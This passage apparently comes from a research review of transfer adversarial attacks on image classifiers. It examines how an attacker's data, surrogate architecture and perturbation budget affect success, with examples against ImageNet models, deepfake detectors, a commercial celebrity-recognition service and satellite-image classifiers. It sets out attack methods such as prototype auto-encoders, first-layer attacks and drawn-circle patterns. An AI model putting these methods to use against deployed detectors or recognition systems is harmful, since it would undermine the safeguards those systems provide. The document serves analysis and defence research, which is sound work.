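The best result with scraped pictures is 3.9, 10.4 and 10.9 points below the ImageNet result. Jalwana and colleagues conclude that knowing the victim's data and labels helps an attacker significantly. But surrogates trained on about 25,000 scraped pictures still did 85% to 93% as much damage as surrogates trained on all the victim's data and classes.

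### Why the gap does not measure the effect of the data

The ImageNet surrogates were trained on the victim's own images, with about 50 times as many images and 1,000 classes instead of 14 or 24. Any of these differences could explain the gap. The number of classes alone seems to matter a good deal. Going from 14 to 24 classes increased the drop by 13.6 points for one group of surrogates and 2.4 for another, but reduced it by 2.9 for the third. These changes are as large as the gap, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between repeated runs.

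The images used to train the generator probably changed too. In a related test with ImageNet surrogates, Jalwana and colleagues trained it on ImageNet's validation images. If they did the same here, they may have tested the generator on the same images they trained it on, which would widen the gap.

A 1,000-class surrogate trained on images scraped from the web would have been a cleaner comparison. The researchers had already collected images for every class, but checking them all by hand would have been a lot of work.

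The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The tests covered only six classes (trailer trucks, tanks, police vans, military uniforms, gorillas and koalas), and the surrogates were trained on all six. These are ImageNet labels, as are the other eight classes in the 14-class surrogates. Jalwana and colleagues' standard allows this training because it lets the attacker assume that the victim can label the picture under attack, but an outsider whose surrogate had never learned the pictured object might do worse. The largest surrogates also learned ten classes that are not in ImageNet, such as "food" and "water polo", and two of the three groups did better with them, so a partly wrong list of labels need not hurt the attacker. The paper gives neither a perturbation budget for these tests nor the victims' clean accuracy on the six classes, so the drops are hard to compare with those in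 other studies.

Jalwana and colleagues also tested the reverse, using ImageNet surrogates to attack models trained on scraped pictures. Accuracy fell by 31 points on average for two-class victims, 38 for 14-class victims and 50 for the largest ones. They conclude that two-class models are inherently more robust and suggest using them where robustness is vital.

Guessing explains much of this pattern. A model that has lost all useful information about a picture still guesses right about half the time with two classes, but only 4% of the time with 25. The scraped-data models were about 92% accurate with two classes, 85% with 14 and 82% with 25, so reducing them to guessing would lower their accuracy by about 42, 78 and 78 points. The attacks caused about 73% of that drop in two-class models, 49% in 14-class models and 64% in 25-class models, so the two-class models held up worst by this measure.

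### How different a web collection is from ImageNet

In *WebVision Database*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) described a collection built much like the scraped one. They searched Flickr and Google for the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, collected 2.4 million pictures and labelled each with the class they had searched for. They then trained one AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on this collection and another on ImageNet, and tested each model on both datasets.

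| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet pictures | Accuracy on WebVision pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| WebVision | 47.6% | 57.0% |

The model trained on WebVision's search results was 9 points worse on ImageNet photographs than the one trained on ImageNet, partly because of wrong labels. When three people checked each of 200,000 search results, at least two agreed with the label for only 66%. WebVision had almost twice as many training pictures as ImageNet, which partly made up for the wrong labels.

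Even people who follow ImageNet's collection procedure closely end up with different data. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set from Flickr pictures uploaded in a similar period, using the documented searches and giving paid annotators the original instructions. Existing ImageNet models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures (a ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%), though their ranking barely changed. Keeping only the easiest pictures restored the original accuracies almost exactly, so small differences in how people filter search results greatly affect accuracy.

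Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, traced the difference to that filtering step. They rebuilt ImageNet from LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web pictures, by choosing pictures from their captions alone. This gave 822,000 pictures in 915 of the classes. ImageNet models were 5 to 12 points less accurate on these pictures than on ImageNet's, although CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, was about equally accurate on both. The rebuilt classes were more varied. ImageNet's annotators looked at each picture before accepting it, and Shirali and Hardt argue that they favoured typical examples, which choosing by caption cannot do to the same extent.

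An outsider can fairly easily collect images from the same source as ImageNet, but cannot as easily reproduce its annotators' choices about which images to keep. Jalwana and colleagues removed irrelevant pictures by hand, which may have brought their data closer to ImageNet than raw search results would have been. However, none of the three studies of data sets tested attacks, and a drop in accuracy on harder pictures does not show that a model trained on them would learn different fragile patterns.

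The scraped collection is also not fully independent of ImageNet. Flickr supplied the pictures in ImageNet, about 60% of those in WebVision, and an unstated share of those Jalwana and colleagues collected. The collectors used the same list of class names. Many of the same people may have uploaded the photographs, and some photographs could be in both collections. Jalwana and colleagues say that the surrogates' and victims' data did not overlap, but they describe no search for duplicates. Li and colleagues removed near-duplicates only between WebVision's training and test sets.

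Two web collections of this kind are better described as differently filtered samples from one large pool than as unrelated data sets. Training the surrogate on one and the victim on the other is a realistic test if the victim's developers also took their pictures from the public web. It gives little evidence about attacks on a victim trained on pictures that were never online.

### Two search engines and eight combinations

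Alecci and colleagues varied the dataset source, the model architecture and the balance, meaning the proportion of training pictures in each class. Their test, named DUMB after these three factors, has eight cases because the attacker can match or differ from the victim on each one.

The researchers chose three two-class tasks: bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task, they built one data set from Bing and another from Google, averaging about 14,000 pictures each. They removed duplicates, checked the rest by hand and kept 10,000 per data set, half from each class. They then trained an AlexNet, a ResNet-18 and a VGG-11 on each data set at four levels of balance, from an even split to one picture of the smaller class for every four of the larger. This gave 24 models per task, and they attacked each model using all 24 as surrogates.

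Seven attacks used a surrogate model, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool. The other six were simple edits that need no surrogate, such as blurring a picture, inverting its colours or drawing a black square on it. The researchers chose each attack's strength to fool the surrogate as often as possible while keeping the average structural similarity to the original at 0.4 or more, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. They tried values of ε up to 0.3, so some changes were probably large. They counted only pictures that the surrogate had classified correctly before the attack.

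Attacks worked best when the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. When the architectures differed, Alecci and colleagues call the attacks "almost unsuccessful". The most effective attack was TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM that improves transfer by making the perturbation depend less on the exact position of objects in a picture. It fooled the men-or-women models nearly every time in four of the eight cases, presumably the four with matching architectures. Simple edits beat the model-based attacks in 24% of comparisons on bikes and cats and 30% on men or women, mostly when the architectures differed.

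The DUMB paper gives its results by case only in charts, but Marchiori and colleagues' hardening figures cover the same eight cases and allow a rough estimate. The last column of the table is each case's share of the failures divided by its share of all model pairs, times the overall failure rate of 20.5%. Hardening backfired mostly against weak attacks, so a high figure is an indirect sign of poor transfer.

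| Case | Picture source | Architecture | Class balance | Share of model pairs | Hardening backfired (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | Same | 4% | 8% |
| 2 | Same | Same | Different | 12.5% | 12% |
| 3 | Same | Different | Same | 8% | 27% |
| 4 | Same | Different | Different | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | Different | Same | Same | 4% | 11% |
| 6 | Different | Same | Different | 12.5% | 12% |
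| 7 | Different | Different | Same | 8% | 24% |
| 8 | Different | Different | Different | 25% | 24% |

Changing the class balance has as little effect as changing the source, while using a different architecture roughly doubles the rate. Architecture mismatch also hurt attackers most in the original DUMB results.

This doesn't mean that architecture matters more than data in general. Alecci and colleagues say they fine-tuned their models, which normally means starting from public weights pretrained on ImageNet. If they did, two models with the same architecture started from identical weights, even if one was then trained on Bing pictures and the other on Google pictures. The test couldn't then separate the benefit of a matching architecture from the benefit of shared starting weights. Shared starting weights would also help explain why changing the search engine seemed to matter so little.

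Class balance had a clearer effect within a task. When men-or-women victims were trained on four times as many women as men, attacks easily made them classify men as women but rarely the reverse. On cats or dogs, attacks on pictures of the smaller class needed less perturbation. A victim trained on such data is already biased towards the larger class, so it is easier to push images into that class.

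Alecci and colleagues conclude that collecting separate surrogate data can reduce an attack's success, but their test doesn't support the claim well. Using the models trained on the most uneven data, they compared attacks from Bing surrogates on Google victims with attacks from Google surrogates on Bing victims. The attacker's source differs from the victim's in both cases, so the comparison shows which direction works better, but not how much the mismatch reduces success.

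On the men-or-women task, Bing surrogates did better against Google victims than Google surrogates did against Bing victims, possibly because the Google victims were less accurate even without an attack. On the cats-or-dogs task, results were nearly the same in both directions, yet this is the task for which Alecci and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). Marchiori and colleagues later also found the men-or-women task the most sensitive to the choice of search engine, since hardening protected those models much less when the attacker's pictures came from the other search engine.

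Bing and Google are not fully independent sources either, because they index much of the same public web and a popular photograph can appear in both sets of results. Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each data set but do not mention looking for pictures that were in both. They also checked both data sets by hand to the same standard, and they acknowledge that this may have removed differences that would exist between a real attacker's data and a real victim's. An attacker who searches for pictures in another language, or checks them less carefully, might do worse.

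### Deepfake detectors

Serrano and colleagues tested four of the eight cases on detectors of manipulated faces in January 2026. They trained five detectors from scratch on FaceForensics++, a public set of genuine and manipulated videos, and attacked them with changes of up to 9/255. They used PGD, FGSM and FPBA, an attack designed for this kind of detector that also disturbs a picture's frequency patterns. The table gives the percentage of attacked pictures that the detectors misclassified.

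| Attacked pictures | Attacker's surrogate | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | Same detector | 99.6% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| FaceForensics++ | Another detector | 89.8% | 56.5% | 59.9% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Same detector | 65.1% | 48.4% | 45.5% |
| Celeb-DF-V2 | Another detector | 66.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% |

Serrano and colleagues tested attacks on pictures from Celeb-DF-V2, a second set of manipulated faces made with a different face-swapping method, and about half succeeded. They conclude that attackers do not need access to the defender's data distribution. The tests don't show this, because the surrogates had trained on the same data set as the victims.

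The results on Celeb-DF-V2 are also odd. In the "same detector" rows, the attacker can use the victim's own gradients, so PGD should succeed on nearly every picture. It succeeded on 65.1%, slightly less than when the attacker used a different detector. The paper doesn't explain this, and without an explanation, the Celeb-DF-V2 rows are weak evidence about how well attacks transfer.

Serrano and colleagues then hardened the detectors by making a fifth of the training pictures adversarial. The table shows the average success rate of the three attacks. "Several architectures" means that the adversarial training pictures came from surrogates with various architectures, including the detector's own.

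| Adversarial training pictures | FaceForensics++ pictures, same architecture | FaceForensics++ pictures, other architecture | Celeb-DF-V2 pictures, same architecture | Celeb-DF-V2 pictures, other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FPBA, several architectures | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
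| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On familiar pictures, a more varied mixture of training attacks protected much better against attacks from a surrogate with a different architecture. On Celeb-DF-V2, none of the mixtures lowered the attack success rate by more than about 7 points, and several raised it.

The strongest results on familiar pictures also depend on the detectors having trained on the attacks they later faced. Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third, using FaceForensics++ pictures and another architecture. The unfamiliar attack succeeded 39% to 40% of the time, still well below its success rate against ordinary detectors. On Celeb-DF-V2 pictures, each left-out attack succeeded more often against the hardened detectors than against the ordinary ones: 66.2% versus 51.5% for FPBA, 56.5%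 versus 49.2% for FGSM, and 72.9% versus 66.7% for PGD.

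## Surrogates trained on twenty images

The attackers who used search engines still trained their surrogates on thousands of pictures, but some attackers would have far fewer, for instance if they wanted to alter photographs of one private person. Li and colleagues' 2020 definition of "no-box" allows at most 20 pictures per surrogate, and they built the first practical attack under that limit. It did about as much damage to ImageNet classifiers as an attack using a surrogate trained on the classifiers' own 1.2 million pictures. Later experiments suggest that, with a large enough perturbation budget, an attack can succeed by disturbing edges and textures that almost every image network relies on, so this result may not mean that training data hardly matter.

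### Learning from so few pictures

To alter one picture, the attacker trains a new surrogate on that picture and up to 19 others, all from two classes. An ordinary classifier has millions of weights, so it can memorise 20 pictures without learning what distinguishes the classes. The classifiers that Li and colleagues trained this way fitted their 20 pictures quickly, but on new pictures of the same two classes a VGG network was right 68.5% of the time and a ResNet 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as random changes to the training pictures, helped only a little.

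They used auto-encoders instead. In an auto-encoder, an encoder converts a picture into a set of internal numbers, and a decoder converts those numbers back into a picture. These networks can learn the low-level patterns in pictures from very few examples. But learning to reproduce its input does not require an auto-encoder to tell one class from another.

The prototype method supplies a reason. The attacker picks one picture from each class at random as its prototype, x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾, and trains the auto-encoder to output the prototype of the class that the input belongs to. With n pictures xᵢ and labels yᵢ of 0 or 1, the loss is

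L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − yᵢ) · ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽⁰⁾‖² + yᵢ · ‖Dec(Enc(xᵢ)) − x⁽¹⁾‖² ]

Only one of the two terms applies to each picture. If class 0 is "bus" and class 1 is "lorry", the network must turn every bus into the same chosen bus and every lorry into the same chosen lorry, which it can do only if it can tell buses from lorries. The strongest version attaches 20 decoders to one encoder, and each decoder has its own pair of prototypes. When used as a classifier, the surrogate picks the class whose prototypes its output most resembles, and it was right on 73.1% of new pictures.

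An auto-encoder has no label scores to attack, so the researchers made some from the distances. If dⱼ is the squared distance between the output and prototype j, the probability of the correct class y is

p(y | x) = exp(−λ · d_y) / Σⱼ exp(−λ · dⱼ)

with λ set to 1. Suppose a bus comes out at distance 1 from the bus prototype and 3 from the lorry prototype. Then p is 0.88 and the loss, −log p, is 0.13. If the attacker's changes move the output to distances of 2.5 and 1.5, p falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31.

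The attacker raises this loss with 200 steps of I-FGSM, then uses another 100 steps to look for pixels that push the encoder's internal numbers further in the direction the first stage found. This second stage, called an intermediate level attack (ILA), matters more than the first. When the researchers skipped the first stage and took the direction from an ordinary picture of the other class, the victims' accuracy was 32.5%, only about one percentage point higher than the 31.3% under the full method.

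### Results on ImageNet models and a commercial service

The attacks targeted eight public ImageNet classifiers and altered 5,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy.

| Surrogate | Training pictures | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | – | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
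| Auto-encoder, reproduces its input | 20 | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Auto-encoder, reassembles shuffled tiles | 20 | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Auto-encoder, turns rotated pictures upright | 20 | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Prototype method, one decoder | 20 | 33.9% | 45.7% |
| Prototype method, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 1.2 million | 36.3% | 39.2% |

At ε = 0.1, the prototype method beat the ImageNet surrogate on seven of the eight victims. The exception was ResNet-152, which is closely related to the ResNet-50 surrogate. The method still worked reasonably well with ten images, or even two.

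Li and colleagues also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, training each surrogate on ten photographs each of two people. The service identified all the unaltered faces correctly, but its accuracy fell to 15.4% on the altered ones at ε = 0.1. This was close to the 14.3% reached when the surrogate was a face recognition model trained on millions of images. At ε = 0.08 the figures were 33.7% and 21.9%.

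### Problems with the comparison

When the budget shrank from ε = 0.1 to 0.08, the order of the results reversed, and the ImageNet surrogate did more damage on average and on six of the eight victims. Its results hardly changed between the two budgets (36.3% and 39.2%), while the prototype method lost 12 points. Both budgets are large (0.1 is 25.5/255), and the altered pictures sometimes showed a visible moiré-like ripple.

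The attack on the ImageNet surrogate was also weaker. The researchers ran 300 steps of plain I-FGSM, without the ILA stage that accounted for most of the prototype method's success. Better attacks can make a surrogate trained on the full data much more effective. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), images crafted on a ResNet-152 surrogate fooled other ImageNet models 64% of the time with a momentum version of I-FGSM and 89% with a combination of later techniques, both at 16/255.

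Another limitation is that the 20 pictures came from ImageNet's validation set, which was collected and selected in the same way as the victims' training set, so the attacker had a tiny sample from the victims' training distribution. The experiment shows that a few such pictures are enough, but not whether pictures from elsewhere would work. The face tests are closer to an outsider's situation. The attacked faces came from a public collection called LFW, the two open-source victims had trained on a different one, and the prototype method still did better than the large-data surrogate against one of them.

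### A surrogate that can barely classify

Sun and colleagues tested whether a surrogate has to be good at its task. They trained a cut-down ResNet-18 on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, about one per class, with heavy random changes. It learned its training pictures almost perfectly but was only 2.4% accurate on new ones.

As expected, attacks on this network's output transferred poorly. But earlier research had found that the first layers of a network trained on a few heavily altered pictures resemble those of a network trained on millions. The researchers therefore attacked only the first layer. They changed the original picture until that layer produced similar outputs for it and for a guide picture from another class.

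The surrogate's first layer still differs from the victim's, and they found a way to allow for this. Suppose the surrogate's first-layer weights are W and the victim's are W + WA, where A is an unknown matrix. The victim's response to a picture x is then

(W + WA)x = W(x + Ax)

which is the surrogate's response to a slightly different picture. With a single weight of 2 for the surrogate and 2.2 for the victim, A is 0.1, and the victim responds to a pixel of 0.5 exactly as the surrogate responds to 0.55. The attacker doesn't know A, so the attack looks for a change that still works when both the altered picture and the guide shift by the least convenient small amount:

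minimise over x′ the maximum over Δₛ, Δ_g of d( φ(x_g + Δ_g), φ(x′ + Δₛ) )

Here φ is the surrogate's first layer, x_g is the guide, and d is a distance measure. The change from x to x′ stays within ε, and the shifts Δₛ and Δ_g stay within a separate limit.

At ε = 0.1, this lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet victims from 67.0% to 17.4%. Attacking the first layer without the correction lowered it to 26.7%, and attacking the output lowered it to 50.3%. PGD on a surrogate trained on all of ImageNet lowered it to 14.3%. The paper highlights this gap of about three points, but a better attack on the full-data surrogate lowered accuracy to 9.7%, and at ε = 0.05 the small-data attack trailed PGD on the full-data surrogate by much more. The next table compares the accuracy victims lost to small-data and large-data surrogates in both papers.

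| Test | Budget | Points lost, small-data surrogate | Points lost, large-data surrogate | Small as a share of large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet models | 0.1 | 56.3 | 51.3 | 110% |
| Li and colleagues, ImageNet models | 0.08 | 44.4 | 48.3 | 92% |
| Li and colleagues, Clarifai | 0.1 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 99% |
| Li and colleagues, Clarifai | 0.08 | 66.3 | 78.2 | 85% |
| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet models | 0.1 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 94% |
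| Sun and colleagues, ImageNet models | 0.05 | 24.4 | 43.3 | 56% |

In all three tests, the small-data surrogate falls further behind as the budget shrinks. An attacker with a large budget does not need the victim's data, but the data help a great deal at a budget of 0.05, which is still about 13/255.

Sun and colleagues report that their attack cuts victims' accuracy to 17.4%, against 29.3% for the prototype method, a lead of 12 points. The 29.3% matches the figure in the earlier paper, whose victims had about 87% accuracy on clean pictures, compared with 67% for Sun and colleagues' victims. As a share of clean accuracy, the accuracy left after the attack is about 26% against 34%, which reduces the lead to about 8 points.

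### Attacks that train nothing

Zhang and colleagues object that even 20 relevant pictures may be hard to get, and their attack uses none. They drew a tiled pattern of concentric circles with ordinary plotting software. To attack a photograph, they blurred it to remove some of its fine detail, added the fine detail of the pattern and kept the total change to each pixel within the budget. The method uses no surrogate, training or gradients.

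They tested the attack on 10,000 ImageNet pictures that all ten victim models had classified correctly. On average, it fooled the victims 98.1% of the time at 25.5/255 and 88.7% of the time at 16/255. The 88.7% matches their best surrogate-based attack, which used a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet. On models that distinguish kinds of bird, car and aircraft, 38.9% of the altered pictures got a wrong label at 10/255, compared with 48.1% for the best surrogate-based attack.

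The paper reports that its method leads the prototype method by 29 points, but its 68.7% figure for the prototype method is 100% minus the accuracy of 31.3%, so it includes pictures that the victim models got wrong before any attack. The real lead is therefore probably larger.

Results against hardened victims were mixed. Three networks trained on adversarial examples from several other models mislabelled 57% of the altered pictures at 16/255, up from 2% of clean ones. Three victims from research on feature denoising, which filters noise out of a network's activations, had a smaller increase in errors, from 12% to 17%.

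*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) computed single perturbations that made a network misclassify most natural pictures and also worked on other networks. *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack* (Zhang, 2021) reported that repetitive patterns could fool networks without any optimisation. *No-Box Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Image Classifiers via Artificial Textures* (Mou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) built universal perturbations from artificial textures.

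### A weakness common to most image networks

These results suggest an explanation for transfer that barely involves the victim's training distribution. The first layers of an image network mostly detect edges and textures, and they are much the same whatever photographs the network was trained on. A large enough disturbance to these edges and textures passes through every later layer and makes the output wrong. Unlike the theory of non-robust features, this explanation does not require the attacker's change to contain a pattern that predicts some other label.

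Sun and colleagues' results on hardened victims fit this account. Against a victim trained to resist changes of 4/255, the first-layer attack cut accuracy from 55.6% to 29.1%, while the surrogate trained on all of ImageNet cut it only to 48.1%. Hardening apparently removed many of the subtle patterns that the full-data surrogate exploited, but protected less against coarse changes to texture.

The same paper also tried a surrogate trained on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, as an example of data from outside the victims' distribution. It reduced accuracy to 16.0%, slightly better than the surrogate trained on ImageNet pictures. The surrogate had different labels and far fewer classes than the victims, but the makers of STL-10 took its pictures from ImageNet, so the result isn't good evidence that the source of the data doesn't matter.

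*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* offers some mathematical support by showing that a network's gradient with respect to the picture is always a combination of at most C directions, where C is the number of labels. For an ImageNet model, that is at most 1,000 directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Each model has its own directions, and they change from picture to picture, so this doesn't prove that two models share them. The evidence for sharing is experimental. Directions taken from a reference model with a different architecture and different training data made attacks on the victim more efficient. Those attacks also query the victim, so they show that the models have something in common but not that it is enough for a no-box attack.

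The victim's training data still affect the attack, even when the attacker uses none. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, "shower curtain" was the most common wrong label for five of the ten victims, and ResNet-152 gave it to 76% of the pictures that fooled it. ImageNet's pictures of shower curtains often contain repeated circles like those in the pattern. The victims had apparently learned to link the two from their shared training set, and a model trained on other classes might react differently. When the researchers took fine detail from photographs instead, such as one of a robin, the attack succeeded less than 40% of the time, so the pattern's advantage did not come just from adding fine detail.

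The victim models in these three papers were also all convolutional networks, most of them designed before 2020. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests 36 recent classifiers, but uses cruder changes with no per-pixel limit, such as colour shifts, geometric masks and artistic renderings. Model size and the quality of data curation affected robustness more than the training method did, and some models trained on small, carefully chosen data sets were more robust than models trained on far more data. Resistance to crude changes therefore seems to depend partly on the data, so a weakness found in ten ImageNet models may be milder in a model trained on something else.

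The drawn circles are a useful baseline. At 16/255 they made a DenseNet-121 choose a wrong label 88.8% of the time, about twice the rate of the output-layer attack in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, though on different pictures. An untargeted success rate below that of a fixed pattern is poor evidence that the surrogate learned anything specific about the victim. The same doubt applies to the scraped-picture results of Jalwana and colleagues, whose attacks were also untargeted. Targeted success is better evidence, because a fixed pattern leads to the same few wrong labels whichever label the attacker wants.

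### More pictures and a smaller budget

Bose and colleagues gave their attacker more data and a much smaller budget. In their method, the attacker trains two networks against each other. A generator g alters pictures, and a classifier f learns to label the altered pictures correctly. The generator then has to find changes that still cause errors after the classifier has adapted, which discourages it from exploiting the quirks of a single network. They write the game as

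max over g, min over f: E[ ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ] + λ · E_ref[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

where ℓ is the loss, z is random noise, and the second average is over the attacker's own reference pictures. That term keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures, as the victim presumably is.

For linear classifiers with labels of +1 and −1, they prove that the best generator is

g(x, y) = x − y · ε · sign(w)

where w holds the weights of a classifier trained to withstand the attack. This shifts each class towards the other, as the outsider did in the earlier worked example. In this account the best attack depends mainly on the statistics of the data, with the type of classifier setting which statistics matter. The general theorem, which says that the game has a stable solution, assumes an unlimited generator and a family of classifiers that is convex (any weighted average of two members is also a member).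 Real neural networks satisfy neither condition.

In the experiment closest to an outsider's position, the researchers randomly divided pictures into sets of 10,000 and trained the attacker's classifier and the victims on different sets. The attacker knew the victims' architecture. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation limit (ε) of about 8/255, the new method succeeded 87.0% of the time. A version of I-FGSM that randomly resizes the picture at each step reached 84.0%, and a version with momentum reached 56.8%. On handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3, the new method and the random-resizing attack both reached 89.5%.

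The paper also covers attackers who have the victims' training data, which allows a rough estimate of how much that data helps. It reports those results as error rates, which include the 13.1% of clean pictures that the ResNet-18 victims mislabel. Excluding those mistakes, the new method succeeds about 97% of the time, compared with 87% on separate sets. The random-resizing attack rises from 84% to about 89% and the momentum attack from 57% to about 71%. The number of pictures may explain part of this difference, since the models trained on separate sets had only 10,000 each.

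An attacker with 10,000 pictures from the right distribution can therefore do well with less than a third of the budget that the prototype method used. But these were small pictures in ten classes, where attacks transfer far more easily than on ImageNet, and Bose and colleagues call scaling the method to ImageNet a major challenge. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the method raised the error rate only from 12.9% to 21.6%.

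## Satellite image classifiers: shared data compared with shared weights

An outsider who wants to fool a classifier of satellite or aerial images may be able to train on the same data as the victim, because researchers in this field reuse a few public image collections. The outsider may also be able to download most of the victim's weights, because many of these researchers start from public networks pretrained on ImageNet. Two groups have each tested one of these approaches on the same two data sets, and both attacks cut average accuracy from around 90% or more to below 30%. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the group that tested shared weights, whose attacks did 23 to 32 percentage points more damage when the attacker held the victim's own pretrained weights.

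### How overhead data sets differ

Xu and Ghamisi (2022) used four public image collections in *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. Two are for scene classification, where a model gives the whole image one label, such as "harbour", and two are for segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. The last column of the table gives the length in pixels of a 4.5-metre car.

| Data set | Task | Source | Width of one pixel on the ground | Length of a car |
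|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | Scenes, 21 classes | US Geological Survey aerial photographs | 0.3 m | 15 pixels |
| AID | Scenes, 30 classes | Google Earth | 0.5 to 8 m | 0.6 to 9 pixels |
| Vaihingen | Segmentation, 6 classes | Aerial camera over one German town | 0.09 m | 50 pixels |
| Zurich Summer | Segmentation, 8 classes | QuickBird satellite over Zurich, August 2002 | 0.62 m | 7 pixels |

Resolution limits which patterns an image can contain. A UCM image covers a square about 77 metres wide, while an AID image covers one between 300 metres and 4.8 kilometres wide. A model trained on images at 0.3 metres per pixel can use the texture of a roof or a row of parked cars. That texture isn't visible at 8 metres per pixel, so an attack that relies on it would probably do little.

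The sensor also matters, because a surrogate trained on ordinary colour pictures would learn different cues for vegetation. The Vaihingen and Zurich Summer models take near-infrared, red and green as input instead of red, green and blue, and healthy plants are very bright in near-infrared.

The UCM pictures are orthoimagery, which means they have been corrected so that every point appears as if seen from directly above. A satellite looking down at a slant also records walls and makes tall buildings lean. Pictures also differ by season and region. If a model was trained only on pictures of Zurich in August, its training data contains no snow or bare trees, and an outsider with winter pictures of another city would have different data even from the same satellite. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also lists viewing geometry, the atmosphere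 and change over time as difficulties specific to satellite pictures.

Datasets of web photographs showing the same kinds of objects differ mainly in how people chose the pictures. Datasets of overhead images can also differ in what the sensor measured, and choosing images carefully can't correct that difference.

### Same training pictures, different networks

For the scene data sets, Xu and Ghamisi used a random half of the pictures for training and attacked the other half. The surrogate and the victims had different architectures. To alter a picture x, their *Mixup-Attack* works as follows:

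1. The attacker takes one training picture from each of ten classes and averages them pixel by pixel, which gives a blur, x̃, that belongs to no class.
2. The attacker feeds x and x̃ to the surrogate and records the numbers at its first pooling layer, f(x) and f(x̃). A pooling layer summarises small neighbourhoods of the previous layer's output.
3. The attacker changes x so that f(x) moves towards f(x̃). A second term, with a very small weight β, raises the surrogate's ordinary loss L. The quantity to increase is −KL(f(x), f(x̃)) + β · L(θ, x, y), where KL is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.
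4. The attacker repeats step 3 five times, adding the direction of each step to the directions before it.

The *Mixcut-Attack* variant replaces the blur with ten horizontal strips cut from ten pictures. Both versions rely on the early layers of different networks producing similar outputs, as does the first-layer attack by Sun and colleagues. Attacking the ordinary loss alone on a ResNet-18 surrogate fooled an Inception-v3 victim on 31.7% of UCM pictures. Adding the early-layer term to Mixup-Attack raised this to 64.6%, and accumulating the directions raised it to 70.9%.

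The next table averages Xu and Ghamisi's results over every victim except the surrogate. For segmentation, they report the mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages over classes.

| Data set | Attack and surrogate | Victims | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | Mixcut, ResNet-18 | 15 | 96% | 28% |
| AID | Mixcut, ResNet-18 | 15 | 93% | 14% |
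| Vaihingen | Mixup, FCN-8s | 13 | 80% | 28% |
| Zurich Summer | Mixup, FCN-8s | 13 | 77% | 53% |

After the attack, the victims' accuracy ranged from 17% to 41% on the UCM scene data set and from 6% to 23% on AID, another scene data set. Much of this damage doesn't depend on Mixcut-Attack, the new method. On AID, plain I-FGSM on the same surrogate gave eight of these victims an average error rate of 64%, compared with 85% for Mixcut-Attack. Both figures include the 6.5% of images that the victims misclassified without any attack.

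In every test, Xu and Ghamisi trained the surrogate and the victim on the same half of the same data set, so the attacker had the victim's exact training pictures and labels. The results show that an attacker can succeed without the victim's weights, but not how much the shared pictures helped, because they trained no surrogate on different ones. Since the attack works on an early layer, a surrogate trained on other pictures might have done nearly as well. Xu and Ghamisi also do not report whether their networks started from ImageNet weights, which would have given the surrogate and the victim a second data set in common.

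### Same pretrained weights, no overhead pictures

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who knows only which public pretrained network the victim's developers started from. The attacker has no overhead images and no list of labels.

The victim models were two ResNets and two VGG networks pretrained on ImageNet. To adapt them to UCM or AID, the researchers retrained only the last layer of the ResNets and the last three layers of the VGGs, and froze the rest. This is a common way to save data and computing time, but it leaves the frozen layers identical to those in the pretrained models, which anyone can download.

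For a ResNet, the victim's score for class k is

s_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

where φ(x) is the list of numbers that the frozen layers produce and w_k and b_k are the retrained weights. The attacker knows φ exactly and knows nothing about w_k and b_k. The attack therefore picks one of the numbers in φ, called a neuron, and looks for a perturbation that makes it abnormally large. Bai and colleagues aim for ten standard deviations above its average on ImageNet photographs.

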